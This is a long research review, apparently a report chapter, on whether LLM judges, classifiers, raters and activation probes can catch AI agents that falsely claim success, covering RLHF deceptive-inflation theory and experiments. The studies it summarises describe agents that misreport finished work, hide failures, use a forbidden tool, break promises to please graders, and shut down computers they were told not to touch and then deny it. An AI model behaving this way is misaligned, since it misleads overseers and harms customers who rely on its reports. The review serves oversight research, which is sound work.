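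The highest score that any of the five judges reached with any prompt was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the full transcript, the same model scored 0.576. The confident closing message may have misled it, but the comparison included only about 200 runs, so the difference could also be chance. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models might do better.

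Three of the judges also received the official description of each task, including the actions the agent should have taken. This barely helped, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring 0.632. Advani concludes that the judges had the information and failed to use it. This seems mostly right, because a careful reader could compare the expected actions with the calls in the log. But the judges may have missed some evidence, because Advani's appendix describes a transcript format that cuts off each tool result after 300 characters. If they read that version, they could not have seen the rest.

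Advani attributes the low scores to judges taking confident language as a sign of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges rated runs with completion phrases about 0.3 more complete than runs where the agent admitted failure. Part of that gap is reasonable, because an agent that writes "I'm unable to process this refund" has given the judge excellent evidence that the refund didn't happen.

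### Simple classifiers

The simple word-counting approach mentioned earlier did better. Advani's two classifiers of this kind scored 0.825 and 0.849 on tasks that had not appeared in training, and a much larger neural network did no better. The classifiers rely on differences in wording between runs that passed and runs that failed, without any understanding of refunds or databases.

Some of this performance could come from how Advani chose the false successes, because their closing messages had to contain a completion phrase and those of the true successes did not. Advani checked for this by training a classifier on everything except the closing message, and it still scored 0.924. But the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data for that check, so the classifier could have learned which tasks agents tend to fail.

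The classifiers also do worse in a new domain. When trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the other way round, they averaged between 0.66 and 0.70, not far above the best judge. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought one classifier back to 0.83. A company could only get those labels by checking its records, so a classifier can make a limited number of lookups more useful but can't replace them.

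The classifier can still help a company decide which runs a person should check. If the person checked the 10% it rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, and half of the flags would be right. The best judge found 13% at the same setting. Advani's table gives the judge a precision (the share of flags that were right) of 58%, but this can't be compared directly with the classifier's 50% because nearly half the runs in the judge's test were false successes. In the full collection, where the rate is 7%, a judge that flagged the same shares of false successes and other runs as in that test would have a precision of only about 11%.

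The AppWorld test measured something different, so its wider gap, with 0.54 for the best judge and 0.95 for a classifier, isn't directly comparable. The judges there saw little more than the names of the calls the agent had made. More importantly, all 200 runs in the test were failures. The agent claimed success in 100 of them and admitted failure in the other 100, and the judges had to say whether it had completed the task. The right answer was always "no", and a judge that gave this answer with equal confidence each time would score exactly 0.5.

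The classifier's score of 0.95 has the same limitation. The classifier separated failed agents that claimed success from failed agents that admitted failure, and anyone can do that by reading the status the agent wrote. Only the customer-service half of the study tests whether a judge or classifier can tell a false claim of success from a true one.

### When a judge seems to catch faults it can't see

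Another way to test a judge is to plant faults in correct runs and measure its recall, the share it flags. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, showed that recall can look respectable even when the judge cannot see what is wrong.

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk where a fixed script handles refund requests correctly. A program then made 300 faulty copies of these runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault, by changing one step in each copy. For example, it skipped the check that the customer was eligible for a refund. For four of the six kinds, the agent's final reply was identical to the one in the correct run.

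The first judge, a small model called Qwen2.5-14B, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. It could not detect the four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, but it still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the kind. On their own, these figures could be mistaken for detection rates.

Mohammadi then compared the judge's verdict on each faulty run with its verdict on the correct run that the faulty one came from. The two verdicts matched in all 151 pairs available for these four kinds of fault. The judge flagged some kinds of reply whether or not the run was faulty. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the correct cases where the agent had passed on an expired or non-refundable order. Two of the fault types occurred only in cases where a refund was due, so the judge appeared to catch those most often.

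Mohammadi calls the difference between the two flag rates paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

Paired discrimination was zero for the four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. The judge accepted true and false messages with the same probability p, so its recall was 1 − p. When Mohammadi ran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on these faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero. An even smaller model given the full transcript had a recall of 99%, because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one.

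When the first judge got the full transcript and instructions to check each step, it flagged all 200 of the faults it had previously been unable to see and none of the 100 correct runs. Most of the improvement came from the added evidence, but the instructions helped too. When the same model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on these faults was 0.69 instead of 1.

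### Evidence that a judge reads and ignores

Seeing the full transcript hardly helped the judge detect another kind of fault, in which the agent did everything correctly but added an invented sentence to its reply. One such sentence was "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the log contained no mention of a subscription. The 50 runs with this fault included four different invented sentences. The judge flagged all eight runs with a false statement about a voucher, but only one of the other 42. In 11 of the 41 runs it missed, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its written reasoning and accepted it. Its paired discrimination was 0.18, compared with 0.16 for the judge that saw only the reply.

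These invented promises resemble false success more than the other planted faults do, because the agent claims to have done something it never did. The judge seems to have checked whether each step followed the procedure, but not whether the reply matched the steps.

Mohammadi also let a language model run the support desk itself for 60 cases, and a rule-based program found problems in 13 of them. The judge that checked every step caught only six of the 13. In the other seven, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and written a reply that sounded as if it had resolved the case. The test used one simulated desk and one small model, which served as both agent and judge, so the exact figures won't apply to other setups. But the judge's perfect score on 200 planted faults clearly overstated how well it would catch an agent's own mistakes.

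A stronger model can do much better at comparing a report with a log if it knows what to look for. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 409 reports by coding agents, together with the logs, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of the ones that human annotators had marked, and 79% of its flags were right. They then built a detector on the same model to check for the kinds of false claim they had seen before. The detector found 87%, and 91% of its flags were right. Both versions could read the same logs, so the improvement came from using the evidence better.

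Yang and colleagues left out claims that the log couldn't settle, so their results don't show how well the detector would judge a claim about a refund recorded only in someone else's database. In coding work, the researchers could not establish the relevant facts from the log for 56 (14%) of the 395 claims that agents had conceded were wrong or unsupported. The share may well be higher in work that depends on records held by banks or employers.

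### An ordering agent whose judge had no say

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a working agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A test program generated the conversations, so the mix of problems probably differed from what real customers would run into. A language model scored each conversation, and a separate automatic gate decided whether it passed. In one set of 100 conversations, people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects, while the gate passed all 100. In another batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems.

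The gate ignored the judge's scores and failed a conversation only when the agent crashed or broke a hard-coded rule. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of them failed. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming the order. The judge had no category for such problems, so it filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The zero therefore resulted from how the company had connected its software and doesn't measure how much a language model can learn from a transcript.

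Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects and the system discarded its observations, but this is not certain. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, but when two people independently labelled a sample of 80, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in nine (11%). If that sample is typical, many of the judge's notes were false alarms. Measuring how much it detected would require something like Mohammadi's comparison with correct runs.

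The two people agreed on only eight of the defective conversations. They disagreed on eight other conversations, and in seven of those, one of them had missed a real defect. They also could judge only from the transcript, so if the agent's log recorded an order correctly but the order never reached the shop, they would have had no reason to mark it as a defect.

### Changes that no screenshot shows

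Agents that operate phones raise the same problem, but their transcripts are mostly screenshots. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs on Android phones and tested 30 combinations of judging method and language model. The judges agreed with human labels on 76% to 91% of runs. Seeing more of the run helped; GPT-5-mini scored 83.8% with only the last screenshot and 90.8% with up to 48 from the whole run.

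Some successful actions don't show up in the screenshots. In one run, an agent added several songs to a music queue through a menu but never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed the songs in it. The human annotators counted the run as a success, but nearly all the judging methods rejected it. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 successful runs were rejected by at least four of five methods, and seven of those runs involved this kind of invisible change.

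The judges also made the opposite error. An agent typed a note with the right text and file name but never saved it, and the judges passed the run because the text was on the screen. In this case they could have seen the failure, because the app still showed the note as an unsaved draft.

Different judge models made different kinds of mistakes on the same recordings. Of the 48 runs that most methods got wrong with GPT-5-mini, 30 were false alarms. Of the 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 were false passes. Switching judges could therefore change a company's mix of errors without making the verdicts more accurate.

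The annotators also worked from the recordings. In the music example, they had to infer from the agent's taps on "Add to queue" that the songs were in the queue. If the app had silently dropped one, the annotators would have been wrong, and Wang and colleagues would have counted the same mistake by a judge as correct. Their figure of 91% measures how closely a judge can match people who see the same evidence. Finding errors that leave no trace in that evidence would require reading the phone's stored data.

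## What does a model learn from raters who cannot see the outcome?

Developers use evaluators' verdicts to train models as well as to check them, so what an evaluator can't see can affect how later versions of an agent behave. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the output they prefer from each pair, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices and score outputs. Developers then train the agent over many rounds to produce higher-scoring outputs. If the raters can't see whether a refund went through, they end up rewarding whatever makes it look as if it did.

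### The value that training infers

Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF selects for when raters see only part of what happened. In their model, an agent's work is a sequence of states, such as "drivers installed" and then "next installation failed". Each state has a reward, a number for how good it really is, and the rewards in a sequence add up to its return, G. The rater sees only what each state leaves in a log, which may be nothing. The rater's belief about what happened is a probability for each sequence that could have produced the log.

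When comparing two logs, the rater estimates the average return of each under this belief and usually prefers the higher one, choosing more randomly when the two are close. Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgements of the real sequences. Given enough comparisons, it infers the following return instead of G:

G_obs = the average of G over the sequences the rater thinks possible, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is

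Suppose a paid refund is worth 10, a false claim of a refund is worth −10, and an honest admission of failure is worth −5. A rater who thinks 90% of refund claims are true scores each one at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. When a payment fails, the agent therefore gets 8 for falsely claiming a refund and −5 for admitting the failure. Training maximizes the average value as judged by the rater (G_obs), which Lang and colleagues call J_obs, but the developer wanted to maximize the average true value (G), or J.

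### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Raters can overestimate or underestimate a sequence. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G_obs falls below G. Lang and colleagues average each error over all the sequences an agent produces and use the averages to define two kinds of bad behaviour.

An agent shows deceptive inflation, compared with some reference agent, if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs, meaning that it looks better and the rater overestimates it more. The definition doesn't require intent. An agent shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower J, meaning that the rater underestimates it less, but its work is worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but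 spends the whole hour with their supervisor on it, leaving no time to plan what to do next.

Their main theorem applies when RLHF selects an agent that is not truly the best and the truly best agent does not have the highest J_obs. The selected agent must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best one. This follows because the selected agent has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so J_obs minus J is larger for it. That difference equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so it can be larger only if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower.

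The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same log, that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the agent with the highest J_obs, and that the rater's beliefs stay fixed while the agent changes. Real raters don't calculate average returns, and Lang and colleagues consider their version of the rater optimistic. The model doesn't include an agent that tells the rater what happened, so the refund example above treats the message as one more state of the system.

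### When does it pay to hide an error?

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, software for running calculations on a graphics card. After installing the drivers, it can attempt the CUDA installation openly, attempt it with a setting that keeps error messages out of the log, or stop. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. Hiding the failure subtracts a further r, which is 1 in the table below. The last column is for a rater who sees nothing about CUDA in the log and thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure.

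| What happens after the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Return as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails openly | An error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides it | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stops | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

Suppose the installation works half the time. An agent that tries it openly has a true average reward of 3.5, and an agent that hides its errors has a true average of 3. But the rater puts the hiding agent's average at 4.5, higher than the open agent's, so RLHF selects the hiding agent. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates the hiding agent by 1.5 on average and does not overestimate the open one.

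Hiding a failure gets a better rating than showing it unless the rater is suspicious enough. If s is the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA, that log is worth −5s + (1 − s) = 1 − 6s to the rater on average. A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding gets the better rating as long as s is below 5/6, or about 83%. With a hiding penalty of r, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), so it falls to 50% for a rater who minds hiding as much as the failure itself (r = 5). The chance that the installation succeeds doesn't affect the threshold, because the two agents leave different logs only when it fails.

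Lang and colleagues simulated the training with many combinations of penalty and suspicion, and the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a related rule from this theory. A worse agent can be rated above a better one only if the rater's extra error in its favour is at least as large as the true value it loses. Here, hiding loses 0.5 in true value and gains 1.5 from the rater's error.

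Telling raters to be more suspicious doesn't always help. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But a rater with 90% suspicion values a log with nothing about CUDA at −4.4, which is worse than the −2.5 average for an open attempt, so RLHF selects the open attempt. The agent then tries an installation that will probably fail, only to show that it hid nothing. This is called overjustification. Below 83% suspicion, the agent would hide its failures instead. No level of suspicion makes RLHF select stopping, because a hidden attempt leaves either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

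### Paying to prove that the work was done

An agent can also waste effort on showing the rater good work. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent that has installed Python can go on to install NumPy, a library for numerical calculations. By default, the log shows only failures. Verbose logging also shows successes, along with a lot of detail that the rater would rather not read. Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 4 and a failure −1. If the installation works half the time, installing quietly is best, with an average value of 2, compared with 1.5 for verbose logging and 0 for stopping.

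A rater who sees only the log can't tell whether the agent installed NumPy silently or never tried. If the log doesn't mention NumPy and the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent installed it, the rater values the log at 0.5. The same rater values a verbose log at 1.5, so RLHF selects an agent that clutters the log to prove that it installed NumPy. A rater who thinks the chance is 90% values the log without NumPy at 4.5, so RLHF selects an agent that installs only Python and leaves the rater to assume that it installed NumPy too.

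The switch comes at 30% trust in this case, and in general at (p(6 − r) − 1)/5, where p is the chance of success and r is the penalty for the verbose log. Simulated behaviour matched this formula in all but four settings. RLHF does not select the quiet installation at any level of trust, because its successes look the same as stopping and its failures look worse.

### When a perfect model of the rater is not enough

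RLHF goes wrong in these examples partly because it is designed as if raters see everything. A developer who knew what the raters saw and believed could correct for that, but Lang and colleagues prove that the raters' choices may still fit more than one goal.

A model can't learn differences in value that cancel out when the rater averages over cases that look the same. For example, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched error messages off. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, valuing both at 10 leads to the same comparisons as valuing a success with error messages on at 0 and one with them off at 20, because the average is 10 either way. More comparisons won't show which values the rater holds, but an agent trained on the values 0 and 20 would always switch error messages off.

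Lang and colleagues call the set of undetectable differences the ambiguity and write it as ker B ∩ im Γ. The map Γ (gamma) adds up the rewards of states into returns, and its image, im Γ, contains every pattern of returns that some set of rewards could produce. The map B turns returns into what the rater expects from each log, and its kernel, ker B, contains every change in returns that leaves all those expectations unchanged. A change that belongs to both sets alters the goal without altering any comparison. If the only such change is zero, the comparisons determine the return up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which agent is best.

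The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The rater is unsure about only one log, and comparing the others is enough to work out the value of stopping after Python, which leaves only one possible value for a quiet success.

Lang and colleagues then tried the correction in four simulated settings, all with r = 1. They gave the training program the rater's exact beliefs.

| Task | Chance of success | What the rater thinks when the log shows nothing | Standard RLHF selects | Corrected RLHF selects | Best choice |
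|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Install openly |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Install openly | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% chance of a quiet success | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% chance of a quiet success | Install with verbose logging | Install quietly | Install quietly |

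The correction led to the best choice in three of the four settings. It failed in one of the two CUDA settings, where the theory predicts that ambiguity could cause failure. The other CUDA setting is also ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck, so only the two NumPy results really support the method.

Another of their theorems shows that if there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return. They also construct a case with ambiguity in which the correction may produce a worse agent than standard RLHF would.

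The corrected method gives different values to outcomes that look identical to the rater, so the training program needs data on which outcome occurred, which it had in the simulations. But a company whose training program can read the payment database could reward real refunds directly. Modelling the rater would be more useful where the program has data on what happened but not on how much people care about it.

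### What raters believe, and what assistants withhold

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's belief as a list of features and how strongly the rater thinks each one is present, because nobody has a probability in mind for every possible history of a payment system. The paper's example is a 2017 experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand. The raters sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only hovering in front of the ball. A developer who knew this could count their approval in favour of grasping, which the raters wanted, rather than hovering.

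In this version, the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about the logs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Developers don't know which features raters have in mind, but Lang and Forré prove that they can use a richer list of features if it can represent everything the raters' list can and has no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a list from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their paper is purely theoretical. Lang and colleagues had also suggested letting raters ask the agent about what they can't see.

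An assistant that withholds information doesn't necessarily have bad goals. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that shares the goals of the person it helps but has to learn what they are. The paper defines interference as leaving the person with less information than another action with otherwise the same effects would have. It proves that the best possible assistant sometimes has to do this. For example, the assistant might hide the details of a faulty product because it has no other way to signal that the product is faulty. It might also interfere to learn the person's preferences from their choices, or to make a decision easier for someone who makes more mistakes when they have all the facts.

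Emmons and colleagues also show that a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about what happened, though with less certainty. The rater in the CUDA example doesn't know the policy. Once training has produced an agent that always tries to install CUDA and hides its errors, every log that shows nothing about CUDA comes from a hidden failure, but the rater still puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. Telling the rater the real rate would push their suspicion past the threshold, but someone would have to check something other than the logs to find that rate.

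### Evidence from trained language models

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an experiment that closely matches the situation the theory describes. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one group of tasks, a user asks for help with a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the user might not want to take the trip after all.

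Williams and colleagues started with a model that had ordinary safety training and almost always behaved acceptably, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds across the tasks they tried. Mixing in more safety training did little to reduce this behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

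Simulated users may be easier to fool than people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human raters to test small models before and after RLHF. In one task, raters had three minutes to judge whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. After RLHF, the raters' approval rate rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, but the model's accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

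These raters could read the passage but had limited time, and with more of it they might have caught many of the errors. More time wouldn't help a rater who can't open the payment database, so the effect could be larger for refunds, but Wen and colleagues didn't test a case like that.

Li, Liu and colleagues trained three small models to answer questions by searching, and gave them a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. Before training, the models used the tool in less than 1% of runs. After training that rewarded only the visible outcome, they used it in at least 99.7%. They passed the results off as ordinary web search in only 5% to 15% of runs, so the training taught cheating more reliably than lying about it. The paper's figures don't support its description of deception rising to nearly 100% in all three of its tasks. In a role-playing task, one model's deception rate fell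 from 69% to 31%.

Li, Liu and colleagues then added a monitor that read the whole log and kept learning as the agent changed, and use of the forbidden tool fell to zero. The monitor could see what the original grader had missed, but it would help less with a bank payment that fails after the log ends.

These experiments support the theory's basic prediction that training on approval can make a model look better without making it better. They also show that ordinary training can produce such behaviour quickly, which the theory doesn't cover. But they don't test the theory's numbers, because none of them varied how suspicious the raters were. We therefore can't tell whether a language model would start admitting failures at 83% suspicion or at any other level. None of the experiments measured overjustification either, so the evidence for it comes only from the proofs and simulations. The simulations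 used the same few states and formulas as the proofs, so their close match mainly confirms that the algebra is correct.

### Learning to side with the grader

An agent can satisfy Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation without knowing that a rater exists. A more capable model might learn that something is grading it, work out what the grader wants and aim for that. Its behaviour could then change as soon as it believed the grader wanted something else.

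*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward-seeking in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a single training run without safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the automatic grader rewarded one behaviour while OpenAI's leadership or the users preferred the opposite, and a matching set reversed these preferences. The difference in behaviour between a copy trained on one set and a copy trained on the other shows how far the model sides with the grader.

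One test required the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then gave it a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise. When the documents described a grader that rewarded completed tasks and leadership that wanted honesty, a late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when these preferences were reversed. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run.

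Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. The rise was much clearer on some sets than on others. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same comparison for another model, Kimi K2.5, gave shifts of 15 and 2 points.

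The results for o3 come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways too. Højmark and colleagues also varied what the model believed the grader wanted, not what the grader could see. Still, a model that sides with a grader that rewards completed tasks could easily go on to claim that a refund succeeded when the grader cannot check. A model like the late version of o3 might report failed refunds honestly only as long as it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

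## Can the model be made to say what it knows about the outcome?

An agent's input often includes evidence that its evaluator has not seen. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, the model's input included an error message that the simulated users couldn't see. If developers could get a model to report such facts reliably, an evaluator would have less need to open the record. The company can sometimes show the evaluator the agent's log instead, but if the log contains other customers' data or runs to thousands of lines that few people could follow, the model may be the most convenient source.

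Researchers often say a model "knows" a fact when its internal calculations contain information about it, whether or not its answers reflect that information.

### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then picks a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. The footage would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must in some form have computed what the plan does to the camera.

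The researchers consider adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in cases they can't check.

Two different reporters would get the same score in this training, whatever the scoring rule. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with whatever a person watching the footage would believe. The person's belief is correct in every training case, so the two reporters give the same answers. If a plan makes the camera show the diamond in place when it is gone, the direct translator answers that it is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

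Mistakes in the training data make things worse. If the people who label 1,000 training cases get 20 of them wrong, a direct translator that is always right matches 980 labels, while the human simulator matches all 1,000.

A company that trained an agent to report on refunds would face the same problem. It could score the agent's reports on payments that its staff can look up, but a model would also get full marks on those if it had learned to write "paid" whenever a reviewer would believe it.

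### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however the predictor represented the world, so they rejected a remedy as soon as they could describe a plausible case where it failed. Their counterexamples show how a remedy could fail, but not how often it would.

The first approach was to improve the training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitates the second person would get some of these cases wrong. But a reporter could instead imitate a more careful observer who checks for every trick a human might think of. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics no human understands.

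AI assistants could help people understand more of those tricks. But training a predictor may be a much more efficient way to gain knowledge than any process that also explains that knowledge to people, so the predictor could still know more than they do. A more speculative idea is to search for the picture of the world that would let people make the best predictions, and have them adopt it. That picture might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond, in which case people could no longer label the cases.

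The researchers then looked for something besides correct answers that would distinguish the two reporters. Each row of the table describes a penalty that developers could add to the training score.

| Penalty for | Why it might favour the direct translator | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor's picture of the world is detailed enough, the dictionary is longer than the model of a person |
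| Computing time | It can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Imitating a person may take little computing in the training cases |
| Using the last steps of the predictor's calculation | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera shows | If a thief rigs the camera first, the predictor can tell that people will be fooled before it can tell whether the theft happens |
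| Working with many different predictors | A dictionary fits only one predictor, while the simulator needs only the predicted footage | The simulator can recognise one predictor and give nonsense answers with all the others |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | The simulator reports tampering only where a person could notice it | The simulator can learn to pass the consistency checks |

The researchers found penalties based on computing time most promising, perhaps combined with consistency checks. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, focuses on the narrower task of distinguishing predictions that the diamond will stay in the vault from predictions that someone will make it appear to stay.

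### Detecting tampered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned that task into an experiment by building four collections of text examples, each with several measurements of whether an outcome had occurred. In one collection, short programs put a diamond in a simulated vault, and code for a "robber" and a "protector" then changed the vault's contents. The measurements were properties such as hardness and whether the vault's description included the word "Diamond". Sometimes the diamond was gone but every measurement indicated it was there, for example because the robber had left an equally hard rock and other code had rigged the remaining measurements.

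The researchers trained small language models to predict the measurements, then tried to turn the models into detectors of the real outcome. They had a trusted set of examples, where the measurements always matched the truth, and an untrusted set, where they sometimes did not. They did not use the true outcomes in the untrusted set for training. Several of the methods used probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as input. One probe learned to recognise examples where the measurements disagreed with each other. The researchers hoped that successful tampering would produce activations similar to those produced by tampering that had only partly worked.

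Four methods clearly beat the simplest approaches on the diamond programs. In one place the paper describes them as well short of a probe trained on the true outcomes, and in another as close to it. In a second collection, of stories about an AI that had to make a profit and might fake its bank's website instead, the probe trained on the true outcomes was almost perfect and no other method came near it. In a third collection, about whether programs that passed their tests were correct, the special methods did worse than the simple ones.

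These experiments closely resemble the situation of a company whose bank holds the records, because the detectors were trained without the true outcomes of the hard cases. The company would need its own set of trusted cases, such as small refunds where it is certain that a confirmation means the money moved. But the methods ranged from useful to useless across the four collections, and the researchers could see this only because they had the answers. A program could check the vault for the diamond, while the stories had no real bank account to check, so GPT-4 decided both what an auditor would find and whether the money was really there. A company without the records could train such a detector but could not tell how well it worked.

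### Reading the activations of recent agents

*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studies small, fast models that make an agent's routine decisions, such as whether a task is finished. These models receive the agent's notes along with the latest screen or reply. The researchers constructed cases where the notes recorded a step as successful but the screen showed that it had failed. Across four models and three kinds of task, the models went ahead in 53% to 100% of these cases as if the step had worked.

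The models' activations often contained the right answer anyway. Three of the models could be probed. On descriptions of real phone screens with notes that claimed success, their output separated failed steps from successful ones with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance, while probes reached 0.74 to 0.79. In the other two kinds of task, simulated household chores and online shopping, probes scored 1.00, but so did a classifier that read only the text, because failures there left an obvious trace.

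The probes were trained on examples labelled with whether the step had worked, and they did not transfer well. In a simulated shop, the researchers blocked purchases when a probe indicated that a required option had not been selected. A probe trained on constructed examples blocked 95% of purchases, and the agent's success rate fell from 8.5% to 2.5%. After training on 480 examples recorded from the same agent, the probe raised the success rate to 13.5%. Such labels are easy to get in a simulation, but for refunds someone would have to get them from the payment database.

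*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) examines false reports by agents that had the relevant facts in front of them. In one simulated task, an agent read that it was not allowed to shut down another team's computers, then shut them down. It asked for permission afterwards, was refused, and reported that it had not shut them down. When agents had asked for permission after acting, showing them the true activity log before they wrote their reports reduced false reports only from 80% to 71%, so lack of information explains little of the false reporting.

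A probe trained on the activations just before the report predicted whether the report would be false with an AUROC of 0.72, averaged over comparisons within the same model and type of task. A classifier trained on the text up to that point scored 0.79. When the researchers told agents to keep permissions out of their written reasoning, the probe scored 0.81 and the text classifier 0.78. That difference is too small to show that the probe was better.

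Another language model labelled the reports for this test by comparing each one with the simulation's log. Its labels agreed fairly well with separate annotations, but a later blind audit, also by a language model, rejected 10 of 19 "candid" labels. Some of the probe's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that activations can add information beyond the text. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the assistant had stated something it believed to be false. Most of the falsehoods contradicted something earlier in the conversation, so labelling them did not require an outside record. The researchers then tested two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having one of these goals, but only one was telling the truth. With the models'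 reasoning removed, a probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

An evaluator who saw only the denials could not have done this. The argument from identical evidence does not apply here, because the probe gives the evaluator more evidence. The researchers knew the truth because they knew which goal each model had. A goal trained into a model may also be easier to detect than one failed payment in a long day's work.

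A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate when false alarms must be rare. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.979 at recognising runs where an agent had falsified something. With the threshold set to flag 2% of ordinary turns, it caught 56.8% of those runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If the 2% setting worked equally well on 1,000 refund messages, 70 of them false, it would catch about 40 of the false ones, miss about 30, and raise about 19 false alarms. The probe read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as that model processed Gemini's runs. It may be good at judging transcripts, but it could not have detected information present only in Gemini's activations.

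### Failures the model never noticed

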